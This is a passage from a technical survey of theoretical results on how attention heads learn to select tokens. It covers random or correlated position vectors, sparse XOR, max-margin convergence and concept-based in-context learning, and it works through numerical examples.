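This correction has to happen before the query reaches the attention head, and it requires inverting a $q \times q$ matrix for each query. The theorem takes the corrected vector as given, but Wang and colleagues suggest that a transformer of similar width with a few more layers could compute it. In effect, the input encoding partly replaces the orthogonality used in the one-hot proof.

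What remains is the overlap with unnamed positions. If the key–query matrix compares position vectors with strength $C$, the total attention on the named positions is at least

$$\frac{q}{q + (T-q)\, e^{-\kappa C}}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta} = \frac{1-3\delta}{1-2\delta} .$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, the overlap bound is 0.125 and $\kappa$ is 0.875. With $T = 200$, $q = 3$ and $C = 5$, the guarantee falls from about 69% to about 55%:

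| Position vectors | Attention on the three named positions |
|---|---|
| Orthonormal | 69% |
| $\delta = 0.1$, every unnamed overlap at its maximum | 55% |
| $\delta = 0.1$, every unnamed overlap at its minimum | 81% |
| Typical random vectors, $m = 2{,}119$ | 69% |
| Typical random vectors, $m = 170$ | 64% |

The worst case requires all 197 unnamed position vectors to overlap with the query by the maximum amount and with the same sign. For random vectors, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel, and the loss is small even in 170 dimensions. Even in the worst case, raising $C$ from 5 to 5.7 restores the 69%.

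### Convergence with resampled position vectors

The main theorem of Wang and colleagues is about a model that redraws its position vectors throughout training. Every coordinate is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ with equal probability, and the analysis keeps only draws with the restricted isometry property. The model's output is the average of the head's output over all these draws. The theorem assumes a constant $q$, $\delta < 1/10$, zero initial weights and a width $m$ of order $q\log T/\delta^2$. Training on the population loss then reaches an error of $\epsilon$ within

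$$\tilde O\!\left( \frac{T^{\frac{2-2\delta}{1-3\delta}}}{\eta} + \frac{T^2 d}{\eta\,\epsilon} \right)$$

steps, where $d$ is again the number of token coordinates. Together the token and position parts have a width of order $d + q\log T$, compared with $d + T$ for one-hot positions.

The second term is the bound from the one-hot theorem, and the first is new. The new term's exponent is 2 for $\delta = 0$ and rises to 2.57 at $\delta = 0.1$. Even then it is rarely the larger term, because the theorem only covers errors $\epsilon$ below roughly $d/(100q)$. For $q = 3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it can be the larger one only in sequences longer than about 20,000 positions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

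The permitted step size also changes, from $\frac{1}{20 d^2}$ to

$$\eta \le \frac{m^2}{40\, d^2\, T} .$$

This limit is the smaller of the two only if $T > m^2/2$. For a fixed $\delta$, $m$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, so very long sequences require smaller steps. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where $T = 200$ and $m = 170$, the new limit is 72 times the old one. The experiment used a step size of 1, about seven times the new limit, and still converged.

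Both the time and the step size come from upper bounds, so they don't prove that overlap slows training down. The update equations even point the other way. The position–position block of $A$ is now $C\, I_m$ throughout training, and $C$ grows by approximately

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{\eta\, d\, \alpha}{m}\; \mathbb E\!\left[ s_+ (1 - q s_+) \left( 1 - \frac{q\alpha\,(T \bar s_+ - 1)}{T-q} \right) \right].$$

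Here $\alpha$ is the scale of the value matrix, $s_+$ is the attention on each named position for one draw, and $\bar s_+$ is its average over draws. For $\delta = 0.1$, the true increment lies between 0.875 and 1.125 times this expression. The one-hot equation is the same except that $T - 1$ replaces $m$. If the step size, $\alpha$ and the attention weights are the same in both models, $C$ therefore grows about $T/m$ times as fast in the model with fewer dimensions. Each position has its own coordinate to train in the one-hot model, whereas with resampled vectors all positions share the same $m$ coordinates and every query trains the same comparison.

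The exponent is larger because the proof has to allow enough training for the slowest draw while bounding progress by the gradients of the fastest. For $T = 200$, $q = 3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, $C$ must reach 4.8 to guarantee that the named positions have half of the attention in every draw, compared with 4.2 in the one-hot model. When $C$ reaches 4.8, the named positions may already have 77% of the attention in other draws, which makes the gradients in those draws smaller.

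Unlike ordinary training, the theorem averages the outputs over draws of the vectors before computing the squared error. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues draw one set of vectors per step, so they minimize the average squared error of single draws. This loss is larger than the theorem's by the variance of the output across draws. The symmetry argument works for both losses, but the update equations above are exact bounds only for the theorem's loss.

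### Symmetry from resampling

A single set of random vectors has unequal overlaps, which break the symmetry that reduced the one-hot proof to two numbers. Redrawing the vectors restores this symmetry on average. Flipping the sign of one coordinate in all position vectors, or swapping two coordinates, leaves every inner product and therefore the attention weights unchanged. The new set of vectors is also as likely as the original. As in the proof by Muşat and colleagues, the averaged gradient must therefore be a multiple of the identity, here $I_m$.

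Flipping every coordinate also shows that the position–token block stays at zero for any fixed query token, whereas the one-hot theorem required that token to be zero.

Muşat and colleagues rely on a larger family of symmetries to reduce their two-layer model to 19 numbers. Their isotropy assumption is that the data distribution stays the same when one orthogonal matrix is applied to all items and labels in a sequence, or when one is applied to all position vectors. Independent Gaussian vectors satisfy this, but the vectors need not be Gaussian.

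Isotropy doesn't restrict the size of the overlaps, so the reduction to a 19-dimensional subspace holds for any width $D$, even if $D$ is so small that most vectors overlap strongly. Three of the 19 dimensions belong to the first attention layer, 12 to the second and 4 to the output layer. Isotropic vectors can also be exactly orthonormal, for example if the data generator applies a fresh random rotation to an orthonormal set for every sequence.

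The theorem on training time, by contrast, assumes orthonormal inputs, which require $D \ge 2N$ for $N$ item–label pairs, and trains only the three numbers of the induction head. The queried item always belongs to the last pair. Under gradient flow from zero, the three numbers pass 1/2 in a fixed order:

| Number | What it does | Time until it passes 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | outputs the label that the second layer retrieves | order $N$ |
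| $\beta$ | matches the query with the items stored by the first layer | order $N^2$ |
| $\alpha$ | makes each label attend to its item | order $N^2$ |

The output number $\gamma$ grows first because even uniform attention returns an average that contains the right label with a weight of order $1/N$. Better attention reduces the loss only after $\gamma$ has grown. The first layer's uniform attention gives each label a weak copy of its item, which lets $\beta$ grow, but with a gradient of order $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are large, $\alpha$ grows quickly. All three bounds are tight up to constants.

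Muşat and colleagues justify orthonormality partly by the limit of very large width. A rough calculation with random unit vectors shows how large the width must be. Early in training, the match between the query and the right stored item contributes about $1/(2N)$ to the second layer's comparison, while overlaps with other stored items add noise of about $1/\sqrt{2ND}$. The two are equal at $D = 2N$, which is also the smallest width that allows exact orthonormality. With fewer dimensions, the noise within one sequence is larger than the signal. Averaging over sequences cancels much of this noise, but the theorem gives no rate for that case.

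### Longer sequences and fixed vectors

Resampling also lets the trained head compare any two vectors, including ones it has never encountered, because its position block is a multiple of the identity. Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss on sequences of length $T_1$ is at most $\epsilon$, the loss on longer sequences of length $T_2$ is at most of order $(T_2/T_1)^2\, \epsilon$. The width must be large enough for the restricted isometry property to hold at length $T_2$, which increases it by only a logarithmic factor. A head trained with one-hot positions can't be extended this way, because the entries of $A$ for positions beyond $T_1$ would still be at their initial values.

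To test this, they trained heads on sequences of 200 tokens with three named positions and tested them on sequences of 250, 300, 350 and 400 tokens. One model drew new position vectors at every step. The other drew 400 vectors before training and used only the first 200 until it was tested on longer sequences. Both reached a loss of zero on the training distribution. On longer sequences, the resampled model's loss also fell to zero, while the fixed model's loss stayed at 0.15 or more. The results were similar with Adam and with random initial weights.

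Queries that named five to eight positions were easier. Both models approached zero loss on them, but the fixed model did so more slowly and performed worse as the number of named positions increased.

The theorem probably does not cover the experiment. Random sign vectors with 170 coordinates have a typical overlap of 0.077, but the largest overlap among the 19,900 pairs of 200 vectors would be about 0.3. Wang and colleagues rejected candidates whose overlap with another vector exceeded a threshold, but random draws could not in practice have met a threshold of 0.1, because the last vector would have had about a one in $10^{18}$ chance of meeting it with all 199 others. The head evidently works with larger overlaps than the proof allows.

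Resampling is necessary only during training. Another corollary shows that, after training, the same weights still have a loss of at most $\epsilon$ with any single set of vectors that has the restricted isometry property. A good solution for fixed vectors therefore exists, even in far fewer than $T$ dimensions, but it has not been proved that training with those vectors finds one.

The first nonzero update shows where the proof breaks. If the query is the plain sum of the named vectors, a short calculation gives

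$$\Delta A \ \propto\ \sum_{i=1}^{T} (p_i - \bar p)(p_i - \bar p)^\top ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean position vector. Averaged over fresh draws, the right side is $\frac{T-1}{m} I_m$. For one fixed draw with $T = 200$ and $m = 170$, its eigenvalues range from about 0.007 to 4.3, so $A$ immediately leaves the direction that the proof relies on.

The scores look much better than the eigenvalues. For a query that names one position, this update gives the right position a score of about 2.2, in units where the average over draws would give it 1.2. The wrong scores have a standard deviation of about 0.26, which is 12% of the right score, compared with 8% for the identity matrix. Right scores for different positions vary by about 5%, which later steps would have to correct when a query names several positions. Training with fixed vectors thus starts in a useful direction, consistent with the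 zero training loss in the experiments. But $A$ can now change in many directions, so two numbers no longer describe it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues listed the training dynamics with fixed vectors as an open problem.

### Sparse XOR with fixed vectors

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves convergence on a different task, for one fixed set of random position vectors. The input is a sequence of $T$ independent random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $y = -x_a x_b$ for two unknown positions $a$ and $b$ that are the same in every sequence. No single bit is correlated with the label, so the model has to find both positions together.

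The model has two attention heads with trainable query vectors $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$, each with $m$ coordinates. The heads score position $k$ as $p_k^\top \theta$ and $p_k^\top \tilde\theta$, respectively. A mask removes the bits from the scores, so the attention depends only on positions. Each head outputs the weighted average of the bits, and a fixed output layer returns minus the product of the two averages. The prediction is exact if one head attends only to $a$ and the other only to $b$.

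The position vectors are random points on the unit sphere and never change. One query vector starts at a random point on the same sphere and the other starts at its opposite, $\tilde\theta = -\theta$. The theorem requires

$$m \ge (\log T)^4, \qquad \eta \ge m^{3/2}\, T^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent on the population loss then solves the task with probability at least $1 - m^{-C}$ for some constant $C$. The squared error is at most $C' T^{-C''}$ for every possible input, where $C'$ and $C''$ are positive constants.

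The step has to be very large because the gradient is very small. At the start, each position receives attention of about $1/T$ in both heads, so a change in one score affects the useful part of the product by order $1/T^2$. Since only the query vector trains, the Gram matrix enters the update of the scores once instead of twice. To leading order, the changes in one head are

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \approx \frac{2\eta}{T^2}\,\big(1 + p_a^\top p_b\big), \qquad \Delta_k \approx \frac{2\eta}{T^2}\,\big(p_a^\top p_k + p_b^\top p_k\big) \ \text{ for any other } k .$$

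A wrong position's score therefore increases in proportion to its overlap with the two targets. After a huge step, the softmax gives nearly all attention to the position with the highest score, so even the wrong position with the most overlap must score clearly below the targets. For $T = 512$ and $m = 100$, the largest increase at a wrong position would be about 0.43 times the increase at a target that has zero overlap with the other target. With $m = 20$, the ratio is about 0.96, and a wrong position could easily get the highest score.

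This condition only requires the dimension $m$ to be a sufficiently large multiple of $\log T$. Han and Ghoshdastidar bound the overlap of any two positions by order $\sqrt{\log T/m}$. They also bound the attention-weighted sum of one position's overlaps with all the others. This sum is only of order $\sqrt{\log T}/m^{3/2}$ because positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

The two heads must also attend to different targets. The random start makes one head slightly favor $a$ over $b$, and the opposite start makes the other head slightly favor $b$ over $a$. The gradient amplifies this difference. If the heads started out identical, the leading part of the difference would be zero and they could end up with the same attention pattern.

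The proof uses a lower bound of order $1/(T^2 m)$ on the resulting difference between the gradients for the two targets. At the smallest permitted step size, the score difference is then of order $\sqrt m$, which is at least of order $(\log T)^2$ because the dimension is $(\log T)^4$. The fourth power is enough to separate the heads at the stated step size, but would not be required just to keep the overlaps small.

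Taking one step also avoids the main difficulty with fixed vectors. Before training, the query vectors are independent of the position vectors, so standard probability bounds apply to all the sums. After one small step, $\theta$ would contain a weighted sum of position vectors, and the next gradient would involve overlaps that had already influenced the weights. Here the first step finishes the task, so no second gradient is needed.

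### How much overlap XOR training tolerates

In experiments with sequences of up to 512 bits and position vectors of up to 100 dimensions, Han and Ghoshdastidar found a sharp transition between failure and success. They ran 50 trials for each combination of length and dimension, with 40,000 training samples. The dimension at which training became reliable grew roughly like $(\log T)^4$, but with a constant well below one, since $(\log 512)^4$ is about 1,515 and they tested at most 100 dimensions. Without that constant, $(\log T)^4$ is smaller than $T$ only for sequences longer than about 5,500.

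Another experiment used $T = 30$ and $m = 20$, where a typical overlap is 0.22 and the Welch bound rules out a maximum overlap below 0.13. With the theorem's step size of about 80,500, the softmax model converged within a few passes in almost all of 50 runs. With a step size of 2, its heads separated gradually. The proof doesn't cover this, but the result suggests that the model can learn without the huge step used in the analysis.

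Models with linear attention or with the error function in place of softmax did worse. At the smaller step size, they failed to converge in more than half of the runs.

The required dimension also seems to depend on the rest of the model. For a parity of three bits, a model with a fixed output layer converged quickly. Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained a model with six heads and a trainable output network, which on sequences of 100 bits converged only at the largest dimension they tried, $m = 90$.

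The dimension matters because the theorem is about the number of trainable parameters. Fully connected networks need at least order $T$ parameters for sparse XOR, while the attention model trains only $2m$, or order $m^2$ if it trains full key–query matrices. These counts exclude the $Tm$ numbers in the frozen position vectors. The saving doesn't extend to data, since the finite-sample version of the theorem requires at least $m T^4$ training examples, though the number needed in experiments grew about linearly with $T$.

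As Han and Ghoshdastidar describe it, the earlier proof in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) uses one-hot vectors to keep positions exactly orthogonal. The dimension then grows linearly with $T$ and the number of trainable parameters grows like $T^2$, so the model has no advantage over a fully connected network in parameter count. The two proofs also differ in their models, since Kim and Suzuki's model solves the task in several steps, writing out intermediate results before it answers.

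The sparse XOR theorem does not settle sparse token selection with fixed vectors. In sparse XOR, each head has to pick out one position that never changes, so that position's score only has to exceed all the others. In sparse token selection, the named positions change with every query, so the trained matrix has to work for all $T$ positions. It also has to give the $q$ named ones nearly equal scores. One large gradient step would multiply the differences between the named positions' scores along with the scores themselves, and the softmax would favor some named positions over others. A proof for this task would probably have to follow later steps that even out the scores, and the same overlaps between vectors would appear in every gradient.

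## Correlated vectors: slower selection and different selection

The overlaps between random vectors have random signs, so their effects partly cancel. But in many embeddings the overlaps are systematic, and their effects add up. For example, sinusoidal codes for neighboring positions are almost parallel. The Gram-matrix formula shows how much such overlaps slow selection and when they change its outcome.

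### How overlap slows selection

Take two positions whose unit vectors have inner product $\rho$, and a query that should attend to position 1. The training signals for the two logits, meaning the negative derivatives of the loss, are equal and opposite because of the softmax. Call them $s$ and $-s$. If only the keys overlap, the Gram-matrix formula gives

$$(s,\,-s)\begin{bmatrix} 1 & \rho \\ \rho & 1 \end{bmatrix} = (1-\rho)\,(s,\,-s).$$

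Each increase in position 1's score also raises position 2's score by $\rho$ times as much, so the gap grows $1-\rho$ times as fast as with orthogonal vectors.

Suppose the same two positions are also the queries, and each learns to attend to itself. The overlap then affects both the queries and the keys, so the factor is $(1-\rho)^2$. In this symmetric case, training follows the same path as with orthogonal vectors but takes $1/(1-\rho)^2$ times as long. If both queries should attend to position 1, the overlap between the queries helps, and the factor is $(1+\rho)(1-\rho)$.

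The usual sinusoidal code of width $d$ consists of the sines and cosines of $i\,\omega_m$, with frequencies $\omega_m = 10000^{-2m/d}$ for $m = 0, \dots, d/2-1$. The cosine similarity of two positions that are $k$ apart is

$$\frac{2}{d} \sum_{m=0}^{d/2-1} \cos(k\,\omega_m).$$

At width 512, the similarity is 0.973 for neighboring positions, 0.905 for positions two apart and 0.68 for positions ten apart. Neighbors are this similar because three quarters of the frequencies are below 0.1, where one step barely changes the angle. A wider code would not lower the similarity, because it adds more frequencies in the same range. Even at infinite width, neighbors would have a similarity of 0.974.

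With $\rho = 0.973$, the gap between two neighboring keys grows at 1/37 of the orthogonal rate. If the neighbors are also the queries and have to attend to different positions, the gap grows at about 1/1,400 of the orthogonal rate. A preference that the two queries share develops 73 times as fast as one that distinguishes them. Longer vectors or larger steps speed up both equally, but an optimizer that rescales coordinates separately can change the ratio.

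### When the target no longer grows fastest

In Nichani and colleagues' proof, the parent position has the highest mutual-information score, so its logit grows fastest. Suppose there are four candidate positions, position 1 is the parent, and the training signals under uniform attention are

$$(0.10,\ 0.08,\ 0.08,\ -0.26).$$

With orthogonal keys these are also the rates at which the logits change. If positions 2 and 3 have an overlap of 0.5, each also receives half of the other's signal, and the rates become

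$$(0.10,\ 0.12,\ 0.12,\ -0.26).$$

When the overlap between positions 2 and 3 exceeds 0.25, the parent's logit no longer grows fastest, even though the parent still has the strongest signal.

The wrong positions eventually lose their lead in this example. If the mutual-information scores stay fixed and the signals follow the proof's update rule, positions 2 and 3 each receive at most about 3% more attention than the parent. The parent overtakes them when position 4's share has fallen from 25% to about 7%, and it eventually receives all the attention. The proof's induction still fails because it requires the parent to have the largest logit at every step.

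*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes work by Cabannes and colleagues showing how correlations between embeddings affect the interference between stored pairs during the training of associative memories.

### Positions that no query can select

Overlap can also make a rule impossible. If $p_2 = \frac12(p_1 + p_3)$, then for every query $x$ and every key–query matrix $A$,

$$x^\top A\, p_2 = \tfrac12\big(x^\top A\, p_1 + x^\top A\, p_3\big).$$

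However long training runs, position 2's score can equal the other two but never exceed both, so it receives at most a third of the attention. More generally, a vector that is the average of $m$ others receives at most $1/(m+1)$.

Vectors of equal length avoid the problem. If $p$ and $p'$ are different unit vectors, $p^\top p = 1$ is larger than $p^\top p'$, so every position has a query that selects it. But the lead can be very small, such as 0.027 per unit of strength for neighboring sinusoidal codes scaled to unit length.

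Even when the vectors have equal lengths, some combinations of selections remain impossible if the vectors are linearly dependent. For example, four unit vectors spaced at right angles in a plane satisfy $p_3 = -p_1$. The key that scores highest for query 1 therefore scores lowest for query 3, so without a mask the two queries can never attend to the same position.

### The max-margin direction

The max-margin theory replaces orthogonality with the condition that some weights separate the selected tokens from the rest. Tarzanagh and colleagues study a head with one trainable query vector $\theta$ and a fixed linear readout $v$. Sequence $i$ has a label $Y_i = \pm1$, tokens $x_{it}$ and arbitrary fixed keys $k_{it}$. A token's usefulness is $\gamma_{it} = Y_i\, v^\top x_{it}$, which measures how strongly the head would favor the correct label if it attended only to that token. For a choice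 of one token $\alpha_i$ per sequence, the max-margin direction solves

$$\min_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\top (k_{i\alpha_i} - k_{it}) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } t \ne \alpha_i .$$

The restriction to one query vector is mild when the query input $u$ is the same in every sequence. In that case, Tarzanagh and colleagues show that gradient descent on the whole key–query matrix follows the same path as gradient descent on $\theta$, if the starting points and step sizes are suitably matched.

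For orthonormal position vectors the problem has a simple solution. Suppose that the head has to select position 1 out of $T$. By symmetry, $\theta = a\,p_1 + b\,(p_2 + \dots + p_T)$, and the constraint requires $a - b = 1$. Minimizing $a^2 + (T-1)\,b^2$ gives $b = -1/T$ and $a = 1 - 1/T$, so

$$\theta = p_1 - \bar p, \qquad \bar p = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T p_t .$$

This is a row of $I_T - \frac1T \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top$, the matrix that Wang and colleagues found for sparse token selection.

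Now let position 2 overlap with position 1 by $\rho$, and let position 3 be orthogonal to both. Solving the same problem for $T = 3$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{1}{3+\rho}\left( \frac{2}{1-\rho}\; p_1 \;-\; \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\; p_2 \;-\; p_3 \right).$$

| Overlap $\rho$ | Coefficients of $p_1, p_2, p_3$ | Length of $\theta$ | Angle to the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0.82 | 0° |
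| 0.5 | 1.14, −0.86, −0.29 | 1.07 | 21° |
| 0.9 | 5.13, −4.87, −0.26 | 2.26 | 55° |
| 0.973 | 18.69, −18.43, −0.25 | 4.32 | 71° |

As the overlap grows, the solution depends increasingly on the small difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$. From zero weights, the first update points along $p_1 - \bar p$ whatever the overlap is. This is already the max-margin direction when the vectors are orthonormal, but when they overlap, the weights have to turn by the angle in the last column to reach it.

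A longer $\theta$ slows the late part of training. If the weights are $c\,\theta$, the remaining error is proportional to $e^{-c}$, and gradient flow increases $c$ at a rate proportional to $e^{-c}/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The time needed to reach a given sharpness therefore grows with the squared length of $\theta$. For $\rho = 0.973$, this time is 28 times as long as for orthonormal vectors.

### Convergence to the wrong token

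Tarzanagh and colleagues prove local convergence for gradient descent on general data. The max-margin problem requires each selected token to outscore the others by at least one, and the tokens it outscores by exactly one are its neighbors. The selected tokens are locally optimal if each is more useful than all of its neighbors. In that case, some cone around the corresponding max-margin direction contains no stationary points at large norm. Gradient descent that starts inside the cone, at large enough norm and with small enough steps, converges to this direction while the norm of the weights goes to infinity.

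The definition of local optimality ignores tokens that are not neighbors, even if they are more useful. This makes no difference when the keys are orthonormal and the head picks one position from a fixed set. The solution $p_1 - \bar p$ scores position 1 exactly one higher than every other position, so all the others are its neighbors, and only the most useful token can be locally optimal.

With overlapping keys, a token can be locally optimal without being the most useful. For example, if a head selects the first of three consecutive sinusoidal positions of width 512, the max-margin solution scores position 1 above position 2 by 1 and above position 3 by 1.76, so position 3 is not a neighbor. Position 1 is therefore locally optimal even if position 3 is the most useful and position 2 the least. A head that already attends to position 1 strongly enough will keep doing so, because position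 3 receives so little attention that nearly all of the gradient acts to reduce attention to position 2.

A head can also reach a wrong token from zero weights. Consider six tokens with unit-length keys:

- The best token has usefulness 1.2.
- The second-best has usefulness 1.
- The other four have usefulness 0.

Suppose the best token's key overlaps by 0.4 with the key of each of the four useless tokens, and all other pairs are orthogonal. The loss is minus the attention-weighted usefulness, which Tarzanagh and colleagues' assumptions allow. At the start of training, the second-best token's logit grows 2.6 times as fast as the best token's, because suppressing the useless tokens also slows the growth of the best token's logit.

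In a numerical simulation of gradient flow, the head never recovers, and its attention converges to the second-best token. This happens even though the keys are linearly independent and some query selects the best token. With orthogonal keys and the same starting point, the best token would have the largest logit throughout training.

Tarzanagh and colleagues also prove that such failures come from the optimizer's path. Let $\theta_R$ denote the vector with the lowest loss among all vectors of norm at most $R$. If the best token in each sequence is unique and separable from the others, the direction of $\theta_R$ converges to the correct max-margin direction as $R$ grows. Gradient descent takes a different path from $\theta_R$ and can converge to a different direction.

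Their global theorem for gradient descent applies only to a single training sequence in which all tokens other than the best are equally useful, which leaves no second-best token for the head to select. They show that the theorem can fail with more than one sequence. They also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images for 400 epochs, and its attention became sparser as the attention weights grew. This fits the prediction that the norm of the weights keeps increasing, but it doesn't test whether the model selected the best image patches.

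### Enough dimensions to separate the tokens

Separability is easier to satisfy than orthogonality. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, extend the theory to a full key–query matrix and prove that almost every dataset is separable if

$$d \ge \max(T-1,\; n),$$

where $n$ is the number of training sequences. The selected tokens can then be any tokens, and the vectors can be strongly correlated as long as they are in general position.

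At the width of the gpt-oss models, 2,880, the condition would allow at most 2,880 training sequences of up to 2,881 tokens, far less data than language models are trained on. The condition is only sufficient, so real data may be separable without meeting it. But real text also repeats words, and no head can score one copy of a word above another unless position vectors distinguish them.

Extra dimensions also seem to help gradient descent. When Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues trained the key–query matrix at different widths, it was more likely to converge to the globally optimal direction at larger widths. One reason, according to their theory, is that enough dimensions can remove both stationary points and wrong local directions.

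### Conditions for global convergence

*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves global convergence for normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the weights keep growing steadily even when the gradient becomes small. For any initial direction, the distance between the direction of the key–query matrix and the max-margin direction is at most of order $t^{-3/4}$ after $t$ steps.

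This result again assumes near-orthogonality. A token's squared length must be at least $4nT\,\Upsilon$ times its overlap with the non-optimal tokens of other sequences, where $\Upsilon$ depends on how useful the tokens are. For 100 sequences of ten tokens and $\Upsilon = 1$, unit vectors could overlap by at most 1/4,000. It takes about 16 million dimensions for random vectors to typically overlap that little. The optimal tokens of sequences with the same label, however, must be strongly aligned. Within each sequence, all non-optimal tokens must again be equally useful.

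These theorems are about training a merged key–query matrix, where gradient descent keeps the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, as small as the margin constraints allow. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* studies training the query and key matrices separately, which favors a small nuclear norm instead. Its first theorem does not assume orthogonality, but it requires both matrices to be diagonal. The logit is then a weighted sum over coordinates, and the limiting solution minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to make many of them zero.

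The diagonal theorem also assumes separability, equally useful non-optimal tokens, the existence of a limiting direction, and a low initial loss. The last condition rules out wrong selections because the loss starts below the lowest value possible when even one sequence selects a wrong token, and gradient flow never increases it.

This condition is demanding when training starts from uniform attention. For ten sequences of ten tokens, the best token's usefulness would have to exceed that of the others by about 23. For matrices that are not diagonal, the queries of different sequences must be orthogonal, and so must their best tokens. Each query must also be parallel to its own best token, and the remaining tokens must form pairs whose other components cancel.

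### Next-token prediction with linearly independent embeddings

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, prove a global result that allows strong correlation between embeddings. Their model is a single attention layer without position vectors. Its value matrix is the identity, and its output layer has a fixed vector $c_y$ for each token $y$. In place of orthogonality, they assume

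$$c_y^\top e_y = 1, \qquad c_y^\top e_s = 0 \ \text{ for every other token } s,$$

and that the correct next token always occurs somewhere in the input.

The first assumption makes the output for token $y$ equal to the total attention on copies of $y$. Suppose $m_y$ copies occur in the input, and write $a_t$ for the logit of position $t$. Copies of the same token share one logit, $a_y$, so the log loss on a sequence is

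$$-\log \frac{m_y\, e^{a_y}}{\sum_t e^{a_t}} = \log \sum_t e^{a_t} - a_y - \log m_y .$$

This loss is convex in the logits, and the logits are linear in the key–query matrix whatever the embeddings are, so the loss is also convex in that matrix. A convex function has no bad local optima, so gradient descent cannot end up at the wrong token as it did in the six-token example. Overlap still affects how quickly training converges.

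For each possible last token, Li and colleagues build a graph that determines the learned rule. For every training sequence that ends in this token, they draw an arrow from the correct next token to each token in the input. If the arrows lead from a to b but not back, a has priority, and the gap between their logits grows without limit. If they lead both ways, because the data sometimes favor a and sometimes b, the gap converges to a finite value. The key–query matrix therefore approaches a growing multiple of a max-margin solution plus a finite part that balances tokens of equal priority.

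The assumption on the output layer rules out a vocabulary larger than the embedding width, because the vectors $c_y$ can exist only if the token embeddings are linearly independent. Li and colleagues describe the assumption as a variation of weight tying, the common practice of reusing the input embeddings in the output layer. With exact weight tying, $c_y = e_y$, the assumption would hold only for orthonormal embeddings. In a more general setting, they find that gradient descent can again converge to local directions.

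Li and colleagues' result is asymptotic. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Training Transformers for Next-token Prediction* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2024) gives a finite-time rate, assuming that token embeddings are orthonormal and that each token has a unique successor when it stands alone. Training uses normalized gradient descent in two stages. The first trains the output layer on two-token sentences to predict each token's successor. The second trains the attention layer to select the token whose successor is the correct next token.

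Huang, Liang and Yang give the example of a language with the word order subject, verb, object and punctuation. The sentence "subject verb" should continue with an object, so the attention layer has to rank the verb above the subject when the last token is a verb. They require that, for a given last token, no token ranks both above one token and below another. Under these conditions, both layers converge in direction to max-margin solutions and the loss falls exponentially.

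Max-margin selection has also been extended to trainable token vectors, in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*.

### Words that share a concept

Similar words in a language model have correlated vectors, and some proofs model this. *Provably Transformers Harness Multi-Concept Word Semantics for Efficient In-Context Learning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives each concept two opposite word features, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, with equal length and a positive cosine similarity of at most $\kappa < 1$. Features of different concepts are orthogonal. A prompt contains several word–label pairs that share a concept, followed by a query word, and the model must determine which of the concept's two labels the query word has.

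The model has a softmax attention layer followed by a ReLU layer. Bu and colleagues train the query, key and ReLU weights with stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The proof replaces each pair of word features by

$$a = \tfrac12(\mu^+ + \mu^-), \qquad b = \tfrac12(\mu^+ - \mu^-) .$$

The vectors $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal because $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ have equal length. They are also the directions that a two-by-two Gram matrix only scales, as in the calculation for two overlapping positions. The vector $a$ adds the same amount to the scores of both words, so only $b$ contributes to the difference between them. The squared length of $b$ is proportional to $1 - \kappa$.

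In the new basis, the average query and key matrices stay diagonal throughout training. The coefficients for $b$ grow, while those for $a$ stay at roughly their initial size. By the main theorem, the classification error falls exponentially after an initial period, so reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. The bound on the number of steps can grow like $1/(1-\kappa)^2$, because the random variation in the trained weights must be smaller when the words are more similar. The initial period also lengthens as the words become more similar.

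The theorem covers correlated words and ordinary stochastic training with separate query and key matrices, which makes it the strongest of these results for selection by content. But it requires the concepts to be exactly orthogonal and the width to exceed the total number of features, so it does not cover embeddings with fewer dimensions than features.

Training also starts with part of the solution, because the initial query and key matrices, both $\sigma_0 I$, score a matching word above its opposite. In the experiments of Bu and colleagues, where $\kappa = 0.5$, a matching word starts with about 1.6 times the attention of its opposite, ignoring noise and other features. With 104 features in 1,000 dimensions, training converged quickly and the coefficients behaved as predicted.

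A follow-up paper, *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses a more realistic architecture with a residual connection and normalization. Each word vector is a sum of concept vectors, so the vectors of words that share a concept overlap. Within one task, a word vector is $0.1\,a \pm b$ plus noise, and the correct answer is $a \pm b$. If $a$ and $b$ have equal length, the word vectors with $+b$ and $-b$ have a cosine similarity of −0.98 without the noise.

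The theorem shows that a model trained on question–answer sentences learns to retrieve $a$ from the prompt and add it to the query word, and that its classification error becomes arbitrarily small. Training on plain word–label pairs fails because the model memorizes the vectors $b$. The underlying concept vectors are mutually orthogonal here too.

### Gaussian tokens

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a version of the induction-head task in which the context tokens are independent Gaussian vectors instead of words. The query is correlated with one hidden token, and the model must output a noisy linear function of the token after that one. One of the main experiments uses 16 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between two random tokens typically has a magnitude of about 0.25. Transformers still learned previous-token and induction heads, and the loss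 dropped sharply when these heads appeared. The same happened in larger tests with up to 1,024 tokens and 1,024 dimensions.

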